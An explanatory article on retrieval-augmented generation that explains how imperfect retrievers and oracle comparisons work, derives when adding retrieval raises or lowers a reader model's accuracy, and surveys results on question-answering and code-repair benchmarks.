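# How imperfect retrieval affects language models, and when adding a retriever hurts

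## Retrievers, readers and the oracle comparison

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to a language model's prompt before the model answers. This lets the model use text that its training data lacked, such as recent news or a company's internal files. The two main components are the retriever, which selects documents or short passages from them in response to a query, and the reader, the language model that answers from the question and the retrieved text. Retrievers make mistakes, and a reader given the wrong passage sometimes answers worse than it would have with no passage.

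*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) introduces WiTQA, a set of 14,837 questions built from facts in Wikipedia. One example is "What educational institution did George H.W. Bush attend?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered "Yale University" from memory. The researchers then gave it the top result of a keyword search, a passage about the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, which stands on the campus of Texas A&M University. With that passage in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "Texas A&M University".

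Researchers study such errors by giving a reader the same questions under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the reader gets only the question. In the ordinary retrieval condition, it also gets the passages the retriever returned. In the oracle condition, it gets the question and gold passages, which are labelled as supporting the correct answer. The oracle gap is accuracy with oracle retrieval minus accuracy with the actual retriever, and it estimates how much accuracy is lost to imperfect retrieval.

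The oracle condition also helps separate two kinds of error. The Bush answer was a retrieval failure, because the reader never received the evidence it needed. A use failure is a wrong answer given with the evidence in the prompt. Maekawa and colleagues gave Flan-T5-small, a very small model, a passage describing Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White and the mother of Charles Wesley. Asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, the model answered "Mary White", an error that a better retriever would not have prevented.

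### How a retriever scores a passage

The keyword search in the Bush example was BM25, a formula that grew out of work on probabilistic retrieval in the 1970s and 1980s and that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive in full. BM25 adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in the passage:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) )

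Here f(t) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and Lavg is the average passage length in the collection. The constant k₁ is usually about 1.2 to 2, and b is usually about 0.75. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence counts 1.0 times the word's weight, two count 1.375 times and three count about 1.57 times. The formula lowers the scores of long passages because they match more words by chance.

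An embedding retriever, or dense retriever, compares vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. A neural network converts each passage into a vector in advance and converts the query when it arrives. The score is the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. Training moves the vectors of questions and matching passages closer together, so a passage can score well without sharing any words with the question. But a single vector has to represent the whole passage, so the surrounding text can obscure a fact stated in one sentence.

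Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with the passages that the first search returned. In *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026), an embedding retriever fetches 50 Wikipedia passages, and a 7-billion-parameter language model reads them all and writes an ordered list of the best five. A reranker can move a good passage up from 40th place, but it cannot find one that the first search missed.

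The best retrieval method depends on the documents. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, BM25 consistently beat embedding retrievers, whereas the reverse was true on an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. The difference is probably due to where the answers appear in the documents. For 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus queries, the first 512 tokens (word pieces) of at least one gold document contain the answer, so a retriever that encodes only the start of each document loses little. The SAGE documents are longer and their evidence is more scattered.

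### When the highest score goes to the wrong passage

All of these scores measure how well a passage matches the query, and a passage can match well without answering it. The Bush question shows this for keyword matching. The word "Yale" does not occur in the question, so containing it does not raise a passage's BM25 score. The name "George H.W. Bush" does occur, and it raises the score of a passage about his library as much as that of a passage about his education.

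Embedding retrievers have a similar weakness. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built 250 pairs of documents to expose it. One document in each pair gave the answer in a single sentence, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The other mentioned the name from the question twice but didn't give the answer. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document stated that Ubisoft published the game, in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town. The second repeated the game's title and noted its mixed reviews. Eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

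Those pairs are a worst case, since the foils exploited several known retriever biases at once, toward short texts, early mentions, repetition and exact name matches. In a milder test, the two documents differed only in their opening sentence. The better models scored the one with the answer higher on average, but Contriever, which was trained without labelled question-passage pairs, did not.

Newer and larger embedding models have not removed the problem, and may have introduced a new form of it. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers a question such as "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" and two candidate sentences. One stated that Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria, the other that he died in India. Only the Bulgaria sentence concerns citizenship, so a retriever that follows the question should rank it higher,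 whether or not it is true. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest model in the test, ranked the off-topic sentence higher in 65% of 1,000 such pairs, compared with 37% for DPR, a retriever from 2020.

Avigad and colleagues suggest that an embedding model starts out as a language model that has already absorbed many facts, so its search drifts towards the answer it would have predicted. The more strongly a retriever's underlying model favoured the familiar answer, the more the retriever's scores tilted towards sentences containing it. This held for all eight retrievers, though the correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.30). The 65% is not a general error rate, because the researchers used short template sentences and kept only questions on which the model already leaned towards the familiar answer. The rate for Qwen3-Embedding-8B also ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the relation. Even so, the bias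 is a problem for retrieval because it does the least damage where the memorised answer is right, which is where a reader is least likely to need help, and the most where the fact has changed or the question has several valid answers.

### Recall at k

The usual measure of a retriever on its own is recall at k, the share of gold passages that appear among its top k results. If a question has two gold passages and the retriever puts one of them in its top five, recall at 5 is 0.5.

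Some papers report a different measure under a similar name. Zeng and colleagues use Hit@k, which is 1 if at least one suitable passage is in the top k and 0 otherwise. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports both the share of individual gold facts in the top k and the share of questions for which every gold fact is there. The example above scores 1 on Hit@5, 0.5 on recall at 5 and 0 on the every-fact count. For a question that needs both passages, only the every-fact count reflects whether the reader could have worked out the answer from the retrieved text. Hit@k can therefore be high on such questions even when retrieval often fails.

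### What counts as an oracle

An oracle gap is only as meaningful as the oracle behind it, and papers build oracles in several ways.

**Human-labelled passages.** The most common oracle hands the reader the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how close this comes to a true ceiling. They compared human labels with passages that they had picked for a particular model, by trying candidates one at a time and keeping those that turned a wrong closed-book answer into a right one. These are their results for Qwen3-32B, in percent correct:

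| What the reader received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MS MARCO-FQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (closed-book) | 34.5 | 71.3 | 20.8 |
| Retriever's top 20 passages | 64.1 | 90.4 | 47.6 |
| Top 20 plus the human-labelled passages | 67.4 | 91.6 | 49.3 |
| Human-labelled passages only | 73.6 | 91.4 | 70.7 |
| Passages that helped this model | 82.2 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

On TriviaQA, with the same retriever and reader, the oracle gap is 1.0 point by the human labels and 6.8 points by the model-specific ones. The difference is partly due to the human labels being incomplete. Zhang and colleagues inspected passages that helped the reader but lacked a human label, and found that most were genuinely useful and that the annotators had probably never seen them. The model-specific figure is too high because it relies on the answer key to choose the passages, which no working retriever can do.

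The table also shows that missing evidence explains only part of the gap. On Natural Questions, adding the human-labelled passages to the top 20 raised accuracy by 3.3 points, and removing the other passages raised it by a further 6.2 points. The usual oracle gap includes both effects, because an oracle prompt contains the evidence that retrieval missed and leaves out the other passages.

Human labels can miss evidence for other reasons too. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026), models that received the labelled paragraph still reached an F1 score of only 0.47 to 0.55 when extracting statistical evidence. Some of the numbers may have been in tables and figures, which the researchers had removed. Gold text can also use a limited prompt inefficiently. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) describes a system that retrieves condensed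 notes instead of raw text. On one set of academic tasks, it beat an oracle made of gold chunks in more than half of the comparisons, with the same reader and prompt length limit.

The measured gain from an oracle also depends on whether it supplies whole pages or extracted facts. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, supplying the right pages improved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.1 points and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B by 11.6. Supplying the relevant facts, already extracted, produced the largest gain for every model. But extracting facts is part of the reader's job, so a fact-level oracle overstates what better retrieval alone could achieve.

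**Passages containing the answer string.** Human labels are expensive, so many studies count a passage as gold if it contains the correct answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this shortcut against human judgments of whether 115 retrieved texts held enough information to answer their questions. Texts containing the answer string were sufficient 87% of the time, but the string test missed 24% of the sufficient texts. For the Bush question, a passage about a book from Yale University Press would pass the string test and could even prompt the right answer without supporting it, which inflates the ceiling. The test would also reject a passage that establishes the answer in other words, which lowers the ceiling.

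Checking whether a passage contains the answer breaks down on yes-or-no questions and on questions that take several steps. Zeng and colleagues give the example of whether two films, *Naked Obsession* and *New York* (1916), come from the same country. The answer is "yes", but a passage can state where either film was made without containing that word.

WiTQA falls between these two approaches. Its passages contain the answer, but an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, chose the supporting passage for each fact.

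A third oracle keeps the retriever and improves only the order of its results. Each time the model searches, Zeng and colleagues take the 50 passages that the retriever found, move any that contain the answer string to the top, and show the model the first five. This estimates what a perfect reranker could add, but it does not account for passages that the retriever failed to find, so it understates the gain available from better search. It also has the faults of string matching. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the team's trained reranker scored 0.587 and the oracle scored 0.584, so the oracle is not a true upper bound.

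*FinExam-10K* (2026) uses "oracle" in a different sense, for a score that counts a question as correct if any of several conditions produced the right answer. This is the highest score a system could get by choosing the best condition for each question, for instance retrieving or not retrieving, and it does not measure the quality of the passages.

### How answers are scored

Accuracy also depends on how a study scores answers. The strictest method is exact match, which requires the reply to equal a reference answer apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. If the reference is "Yale University", the reply "He attended Yale University" is marked wrong. Maekawa et al. and Zhang et al. both use substring match, which accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. This allows longer replies but would also accept "Texas A&M, not Yale University". Token-level F1 gives partial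 credit for shared words. If the reply is "Yale" and the reference is "Yale University", precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, for a score of 0.67.

How strictly answers are scored can change the size of an oracle gap. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), answers that were partly right, or right but wordy, made up 7% to 8% of the failures with oracle passages. Counting them as correct would raise a 7-billion-parameter model's oracle score on one group of questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

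Many newer studies instead use a second language model to judge whether the reply and the reference mean the same thing. This method accepts paraphrases and aliases that string matching misses, but the judge also makes mistakes. Fayyaz and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge and list such mistakes among the limitations of their study.

String matching is a weaker measure when the passage is bad because it counts refusals as wrong answers. In the WiTQA tests, GPT models often replied that the context did not provide the information. Substring match scores such a reply the same as the false answer "Texas A&M University", although only the false answer would mislead a user. When accuracy with retrieval falls below the closed-book figure, some of the loss may be refusals.

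## The arithmetic of help and harm

Retrieval corrects some of a reader's wrong answers and makes some of its right answers wrong. Accuracy falls when retrieval introduces more errors than it corrects. Two calculations show when that happens, one using the number of answers that change and the other using the number of questions for which the retriever finds the evidence.

### Answers gained and lost

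Let c be the reader's closed-book accuracy, g the share of its wrong closed-book answers that retrieval corrects, and h the share of its right closed-book answers that retrieval spoils. As a share of all questions, the reader gains (1 − c)g right answers and loses ch, so

change in accuracy = (1 − c)g − ch

Retrieval lowers accuracy when h/g is greater than (1 − c)/c, where c is the model's accuracy without retrieval, h is the fraction of its right answers that retrieval spoils, and g is the fraction of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects. At c = 0.2, the model has four wrong answers for every right one, so accuracy falls only if h is more than four times g. At c = 0.8, the limit is 0.25, so accuracy falls unless g is at least four times h.

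The limit depends on the questions as well as the reader. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen3-32B correctly answered 35.4% of questions closed-book on KILT-NQ, a version of Natural Questions, and 62.0% on TriviaQA. Its limit is therefore about 1.8 on KILT-NQ and 0.6 on TriviaQA. If g and h were equal, retrieval would help this model on KILT-NQ and hurt it on TriviaQA.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* gives c = 0.185, g = 0.08 and h = 0.512 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reading passages from an embedding retriever. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 185 right from memory. Retrieval corrects about 65 of the other 815 answers and makes about 95 of the 185 wrong, which leaves 155 right, a loss of 3 points. The ratio h/g is 6.4, above the limit of 4.4 for this closed-book accuracy. With oracle passages, g rises to 0.146 and h falls to 0.416, so the ratio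 drops to 2.8 and retrieval adds 4.2 points.

Setting the change to zero and solving for c gives a break-even closed-book accuracy of g/(g + h). For the 7B model, this is 13.5% with the real retriever and 26% with oracle passages. The model's actual closed-book accuracy, 18.5%, lies between them.

The formula also works for text that has little to do with the question. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b questions with and without a saved record of an earlier web page visit. Both prompts contained the same filler, so the baseline was not strictly closed-book. When the researchers paired records with questions at random, adding the record corrected 11.8% of wrong answers and made 14.5% of right ones wrong. Baseline accuracy was 20.5%, so the formula gives a gain of about 6 points, which matches the measured average gain. If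 the model had started at 80% with the same g and h, it would have lost about 9 points. A model that good would probably have a different g and h, but the example shows how a study on hard questions can find a benefit from text that would lower accuracy on easy ones.

### Questions with and without the evidence

Dividing the questions by what the retriever found helps explain why answers changed, which the values of g and h do not show. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer, even an incorrect one. A reader can therefore follow a sufficient context and still be wrong.

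Let r be the share of questions with sufficient context, s the reader's accuracy on those questions and i its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy with retrieval = rs + (1 − r)i

If the reader would also reach accuracy s on the remaining questions once it had the evidence, its oracle accuracy is s, and

oracle gap = s − rs − (1 − r)i = (1 − r)(s − i)

Retrieval breaks even when rs + (1 − r)i equals c, which happens at r = (c − i)/(s − i). For a reader with s = 0.9, i = 0.3 and c = 0.6, the break-even point is r = 0.5:

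| Share with sufficient context (r) | Accuracy with retrieval | Change from closed-book | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% | −6 points | 36 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 30 points |
| 0.7 | 72% | +12 points | 18 points |

The change and the gap always add up to s − c, the gain from closed-book to oracle accuracy, which is 30 points here. A large oracle gap is therefore not evidence that retrieval hurts. At r = 0.7, the reader scores 18 points below its oracle accuracy but 12 points above its closed-book accuracy.

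In this calculation, retrieval hurts only because i is lower than c. A reader that ignored useless passages and fell back on its memory would lose nothing on those questions. In practice i is well above zero. Joren and colleagues found that leading 2024 models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context, mostly because the models already knew the answers. Lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and passages that filled in part of an answer also contributed. Raising i from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example lowers the break-even point from r = 0.5 to r = 0.25. A low i doesn't prove harm by itself, since the reader might have done just as badly on those questions from memory.

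*A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) gives figures from combustion science. The retriever missed the source segment for 56.3% of questions, even though the collection had only 2,982 segments and contained every source. Accuracy was about 70% when it found the segment and 50% when it did not. The formula puts the oracle gap at 0.563 × 20, or about 11 points, but the measured gap was about 30. Most of the difference arises because the reader scored 17 points below its ceiling even when the source segment was in the prompt, an effect the paper attributes to the other segments retrieved alongside it. The gap formula needs an extra term for this. If s* is accuracy with the gold passages alone, and s is accuracy with the gold passages plus whatever else the retriever returned, then

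oracle gap = (s* − s) + (1 − r)(s − i)

For the combustion system this comes to 17 + 11 = 28 points, close to the measured figure.

The size of the extra term varies greatly between readers. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents with visual evidence, using a retriever that supplies three pages. When those pages included every gold page, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below their results with the gold pages alone. When a gold page was missing, the deficit was 35 to 39 points, so nearly all the loss for these models comes from retrieval failures. A better retriever would do little for Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost 19.9 and 25.9 points even with every gold page present. In 87% of those errors, they cited the right page but extracted the wrong value.

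### Whether the missed questions are harder

The formula (1 − r)(s − i) assumes that if the retriever had succeeded on the questions it missed, the reader would have answered them as accurately as the questions where retrieval did succeed. An experimenter who gives the reader gold passages for every question can measure the gap directly. But a team working from the logs of a live system has to make this assumption, as does anyone forecasting the benefit of a better retriever.

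Questions that are hard to retrieve documents for may also be harder to answer when retrieval succeeds. Gabburo, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Retrieval Complexity in Question Answering Systems*, scored questions by how incomplete the retrieved documents were. The high-scoring questions included many that combine several facts or depend on dates, and such questions also take more reasoning once the evidence is in the prompt.

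Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, ran an experiment that bears on this directly. They replaced BM25 with three newer retrievers on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and collected the questions for which BM25 had found a relevant passage in its top ten and the new retriever had not. For comparison they drew an equal number of questions on which both retrievers had succeeded. A 7-billion-parameter reader then answered both groups using BM25's passages:

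| New retriever | Right on questions it missed | Right on questions both found |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 24 of 143 (16.8%) | 29 of 143 (20.3%) |
| E5 | 35 of 156 (22.4%) | 44 of 156 (28.2%) |
| SPLADE | 20 of 125 (16.0%) | 32 of 125 (25.6%) |

The reader did worse on the missed questions all three times, though the groups were so small that any one of the differences could be due to chance. The questions themselves may not fully explain the gap. The new retrievers were more likely to miss questions for which BM25 had ranked its first relevant passage low, so BM25's evidence may have been weaker there. The researchers also counted retrieval as successful if it found one relevant passage, but HotpotQA questions usually need two.

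In the worked example, the evidence would have to fix 86% of the errors on missed questions to raise accuracy there from 0.3 to 0.9. That is a lot to expect, since readers make mistakes even with all the evidence. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system, EIR, whose answers to 2,758 of 6,000 questions were marked wrong. EIR had read every necessary paragraph for 1,510 of those questions and missed at least one for the other 1,248. Some of the 1,510 answers may have been right but worded differently, because the scoring required an exact match with the reference.

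Suppose the example reader's accuracy on the missed questions would be only 0.7, instead of 0.9, if it were given the right passages. At r = 0.7 the oracle gap is then 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 12 points, and the formula's 18 points overstates it by half. The formula also overstates the gain from better retrieval. Starting from r = 0.4, where accuracy is 54%, each further 10% of questions the retriever covers adds 4 points instead of 6. The reader therefore matches its accuracy without retrieval at r = 0.55, instead of the 0.5 the simple formula predicted.

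### Why averages hide harmful flips

A harmful flip is a question that the reader answers correctly closed-book and wrongly with retrieval. The 7B model's 3-point loss is the net result of about 160 changed answers in every 1,000 questions, but a model that lost 30 answers and gained none would have the same accuracy figures. Harmful flips can also leave accuracy unchanged. With c = 0.6, g = 0.3 and h = 0.2, the reader gains 12 answers in every 100 and loses 12, so accuracy stays at 60% even though one in five of the answers it got right closed-book is now wrong.

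A net gain can hide flips in the same way. The system in *Return or Revise?* (2026) revises draft answers using retrieved passages. With the retriever DPR, revision corrected 9.32% of all drafts and turned 3.05% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 6.27 points, with about one correct answer lost for every three gained. Revision was more likely to make a correct draft wrong when no retrieved passage contained the answer. This happened to 16.5% of such drafts with DPR and 21.1% with a reranker added.

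Some summary measures of harm are also easy to misread. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines the no-degradation rate as the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the closed-book answer. This includes questions that the model gets wrong both ways, so with right-or-wrong scoring the rate equals 1 − ch. The 7B model would score 90.5% even though, with retrieval, it gets wrong half of the questions it answered correctly closed-book.

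Upgrading a retriever carries the same risk. On Natural Questions, Irankhah and Arif found that E5 placed a relevant passage in the top ten for 2,959 of 3,452 questions, up from 1,600 for BM25, but it missed 63 questions that BM25 had covered. When only the top passage counted, the new retrievers missed between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions that BM25 had covered, depending on the dataset and retriever. In their HotpotQA test, the 7B reader had already answered about four in five of the affected questions wrongly with BM25's passages, so few of these losses turned a right answer into a wrong one, though a stronger reader would have more right answers to lose.

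A count of flips includes answers that change for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Yang and colleagues re-sent 1,124 identical requests a day later, and 82 of them received a different score. Random changes in both directions partly cancel in an average, but each one adds to a count of flips. They inflate h most when c is low, because there are few right answers to divide by. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a study of language models as judges of whether research ideas are new, deals with this by repeating calls. Retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into incorrect ones. For closer study, the paper considered only ideas on which all three calls were right without retrieval and all three were wrong with it.

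### C-RAG's guarantee and its conditions

Retrieval can lower accuracy, so a proof that it reduces errors must rest on conditions that exclude such cases. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) give such a proof in *C-RAG*. They measure a model's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance as 1 minus the overlap between its output and a reference text. They use the average risk on a set of calibration examples to compute an upper bound on the model's risk that holds with a chosen probability, 90% in their experiments. Their theorem gives conditions under which this bound is probably lower with retrieval than without it.

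The proof assumes that the retriever, on average, scores matching examples above non-matching ones, and that the difference between those scores does not vary too much. Kang and colleagues summarise this variation in a number V, which must be below 1. They show that as the collection grows, the expected share of matching examples among those retrieved rises to at least about 90%. The proof's reader is a transformer with one attention layer that treats each retrieved example as one token. It must do better than chance without retrieval and give matching examples some minimum amount of attention. Those examples then push its output towards the right answer, which lowers the risk measured on the calibration set and therefore the bound.

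For a sufficiently large collection, the probability that retrieval lowers the bound is at least

1 − p − 25/(16N)

where N is the number of retrieved examples and p is an error term that shrinks with more calibration data and a better reader. With N = 15 the last term is about 0.10, so the guarantee cannot exceed roughly 90%. A further theorem extends the result to test questions that differ moderately from the calibration examples, with a weaker guarantee. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the bound fell as the researchers retrieved more examples, and this held for all four retrievers they tried, including BM25.

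The theorem requires a collection of solved examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, with at least five examples of even the rarest correct output. A further condition can raise that minimum, which is at least 85 for a collection of a million entries with V = 0.5. Many factual questions depend on a single passage, so they fall outside the theorem. The proof guarantees that r is near 0.9 before the reader plays any part, whereas the losses in the worked example above occur when r is below 0.5. The theorem also concerns average risk, so even where its conditions hold, individual answers can still change from right to wrong.

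## The loss when a model searches once

The simplest retrieval system sends one query, puts the results in the prompt and answers. In published tests of such systems, the oracle gap has ranged from under 10 points to over 40. The gap depends on the reader as well as the retriever, because a reader that cannot use the right passage loses little when the retriever misses it.

### Questions with short factual answers

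Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, compared closed-book answers with answers from retrieved and gold passages on three sets of questions. ASQA contains ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and QAMPARI asks for lists whose items appear in many different passages. The main reader was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The score is the percentage of reference answers that appear in its reply:

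| What the reader received | Natural Questions | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (closed-book) | 46.7 | 27.3 | 17.1 |
| Ten passages from BGE | 56.8 | 38.7 | 21.5 |
| Ten passages from ColBERT | 64.2 | 41.6 | 29.8 |
| Gold passages only | 84.6 | 50.7 | 39.2 |

BGE represents each passage as one vector, while ColBERT compares the individual terms of the question and the passage. On Natural Questions, the oracle gap was 28 points with BGE and 20 with ColBERT. The reader scored 46.7% closed-book. A single passage from BGE lowered the score to 37.9%, while a single passage from ColBERT raised it to 49.6%. With ten passages from either retriever, the reader beat its closed-book score.

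Newer systems still fall well short of an oracle, which gives the reader the evidence directly. *Tessera* (2026) tests a system that answers questions from web pages, using 715 questions. On 622 of them, a simpler pipeline that kept its top three results had failed to give the reader the evidence. The oracle produced 210 more right answers than that pipeline, and only 8 of these came from the 93 questions where the reader already had the evidence. Tessera recovered 114 of the 210, which left it 13.4 percentage points behind the oracle. The gap is probably smaller for questions in general, since most of the 715 were cases where simpler retrieval had failed.

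The researchers also checked whether extra text alone could explain the gain. They supplied a different chunk of similar length from the page containing the evidence, and overall accuracy stayed at the baseline.

In *M4-RAG* (2025), a benchmark of questions about images in many languages, every model scored 94% to 99% on the CVQA dataset with oracle context. With the largest models, the best retrieval setups reached 64% to 74%. On the WorldCuisines dataset, the oracle scores were 74% to 80% and the retrieval scores were 62% to 68%. The gap widened with model size because larger models used the oracle context well but struggled to extract useful information from imperfect results.

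### Questions that combine several statements

BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, studied questions that can be answered only by combining several facts. Their main dataset, EntailmentBank, gives up to 25 short statements per question, mixing gold statements with distractors. One of their examples is "Phobos should be classified as which type of body?" The answer, a moon, follows from three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a kind of planet, and moons orbit planets. Two of these do not mention Phobos, so a retriever that ranks statements by their similarity to the question puts them near the bottom. Contriever, the best retriever tested, picked only 47% of the gold statements when it returned as many statements as there were gold ones.

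The researchers then gave the readers gold statements alone, gold statements mixed with distractors, or statements a retriever had picked. Flan-T5, an open model that had about 250 million parameters in this test, scored 8.7% lower with distractors added than with gold statements alone, and 28.6% lower with five statements from Contriever. Missing evidence therefore seems to have lowered the score more than irrelevant text did.

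They also traced errors on 340 questions. Contriever missed at least one gold statement on nearly 85% of them, and Flan-T5 answered 19% of those correctly. When Contriever found everything, Flan-T5 answered 34% correctly. By the gap formula, perfect retrieval would raise accuracy by about 13 points, from 21% to 34%, and leave two thirds of the questions wrong. This suggests the reader is also weak, though BehnamGhader and colleagues attribute more of the failures to the retriever. Some of the errors came from the scoring. When the researchers read 50 answers that Flan-T5 had given from a single statement containing the answer, 32% were correct but had low F1 scores because of their wording.

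Reader models have since improved, and missing evidence now explains more of the loss. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tests three models on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that draw on several documents. The models scored 22 to 44 points higher when given a long prompt guaranteed to contain the gold sources than when given the top ten results of a search over the whole collection. The comparison used only 50 questions, so each one moves a score by 2 points, and the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

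*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) gives the clearest sign that newer models read evidence better than Flan-T5. Its system answers business questions from databases and documents in several steps, so its ordinary scores do not measure a single search. Given the gold evidence for every step, the system answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly. Flan-T5's 34% came from different questions and stricter scoring, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

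### Finding the right code

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the oracle comparison on software tasks. They collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects and asked models to write a patch (a set of code edits) that would pass the project's tests. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far more than the models of the time could read, so the researchers used BM25 to pick files to fill the prompt. In the oracle condition, the model instead received the files that the developers had changed in their fix.

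Claude 2, the best model in the original test, resolved 1.96% of the tasks with BM25 and 4.8% with the oracle files. When the researchers cut the oracle files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, Claude 2 resolved 5.9%. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, BM25 retrieved none of the oracle files in almost half of the tasks. Supplying the right files still gained less than 3 percentage points, because Claude 2 could not write most of the fixes even with them.

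Raising the limit on retrieved code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased BM25's average recall of the oracle files from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, repeated the design with newer models. Their 102 tasks ask a model to make a named function in one of three Python libraries run faster without changing what it does. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the model's patch passed the correctness tests:

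| Model | Oracle files | BM25 files | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4 | 68.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 55.9 | 39.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 50.0 | 57.8 | −7.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23.5 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Five of the six models had a larger gap than Claude 2 did in 2023. The tasks differ, but models that can do more with the right file should have a wider gap. Gemini 3.1 Flash passed eight more tasks with BM25. This could be due to chance or to the measure, since a patch to an irrelevant file can pass by leaving the tested behaviour unchanged.

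Passing the tests shows only that the code still works, and the oracle files did little to help models make it faster. The highest share of tasks with a measurable change in running time was 12.7% with oracle files and 13.7% with BM25, while the developers' patches produced a measurable speed-up on 93.1%. Oracle files did not give the highest pass rates either. Three of the models passed the tests on 84% to 94% of tasks without them when working as agents that could explore the project and run its code.

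One reason is that the files a developer edited may not contain all the code needed to understand the problem, as Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) tested this on a later version of SWE-bench and found that adding files beyond the edited ones generally improved repair, but adding more lines around the place to edit often made it worse.

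Code retrievers have improved a great deal since the BM25 baseline. In *SweRank* (2025), a trained embedding retriever placed every function that needed editing in its top ten for 82% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of more self-contained problems. But finding the right place does not guarantee a fix. *SoK* (2026) tests 13 patch-writing setups on 80 operating-system kernel crashes. The setups edited at least one correct file 55% to 66% of the time, and giving them the names of the correct files or functions raised this to 95% to 100%. None of the 13 repaired more than 5 of the 80 bugs. The researchers chose bugs whose first official fix had itself needed revision, so the repair rate on ordinary bugs may be higher.

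Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) found in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* that systems ranking the right file first often still chose the wrong function. When the repair model could edit only the function it received, choosing the right one was closely associated with passing the tests. When it received the whole file and chose where to edit, the link was uncertain, so the value of more precise retrieval depends on how much of the search the repair model can do itself.

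### Whether small models can use the right passage

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, by Sanchit Pandey (2026), makes the strongest case that the reader is the limiting factor. It tests five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. For each model, Pandey separated the questions it answered correctly closed-book from those it did not. The main experiment covers the 756 questions for which an oracle passage was available. These are the percentages correct for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

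| Questions and passages | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closed-book, retrieved passages | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Wrong closed-book, oracle passage | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Right closed-book, retrieved passages | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Right closed-book, oracle passage | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

For the 7B model, whose figures the earlier break-even calculation used, adding the oracle passage corrected only 14.6% of the wrong answers and made 41.6% of the right ones wrong. Pandey concludes that small models are limited by how they use retrieved text, not by retrieval quality, and suggests investing in larger models before better search.

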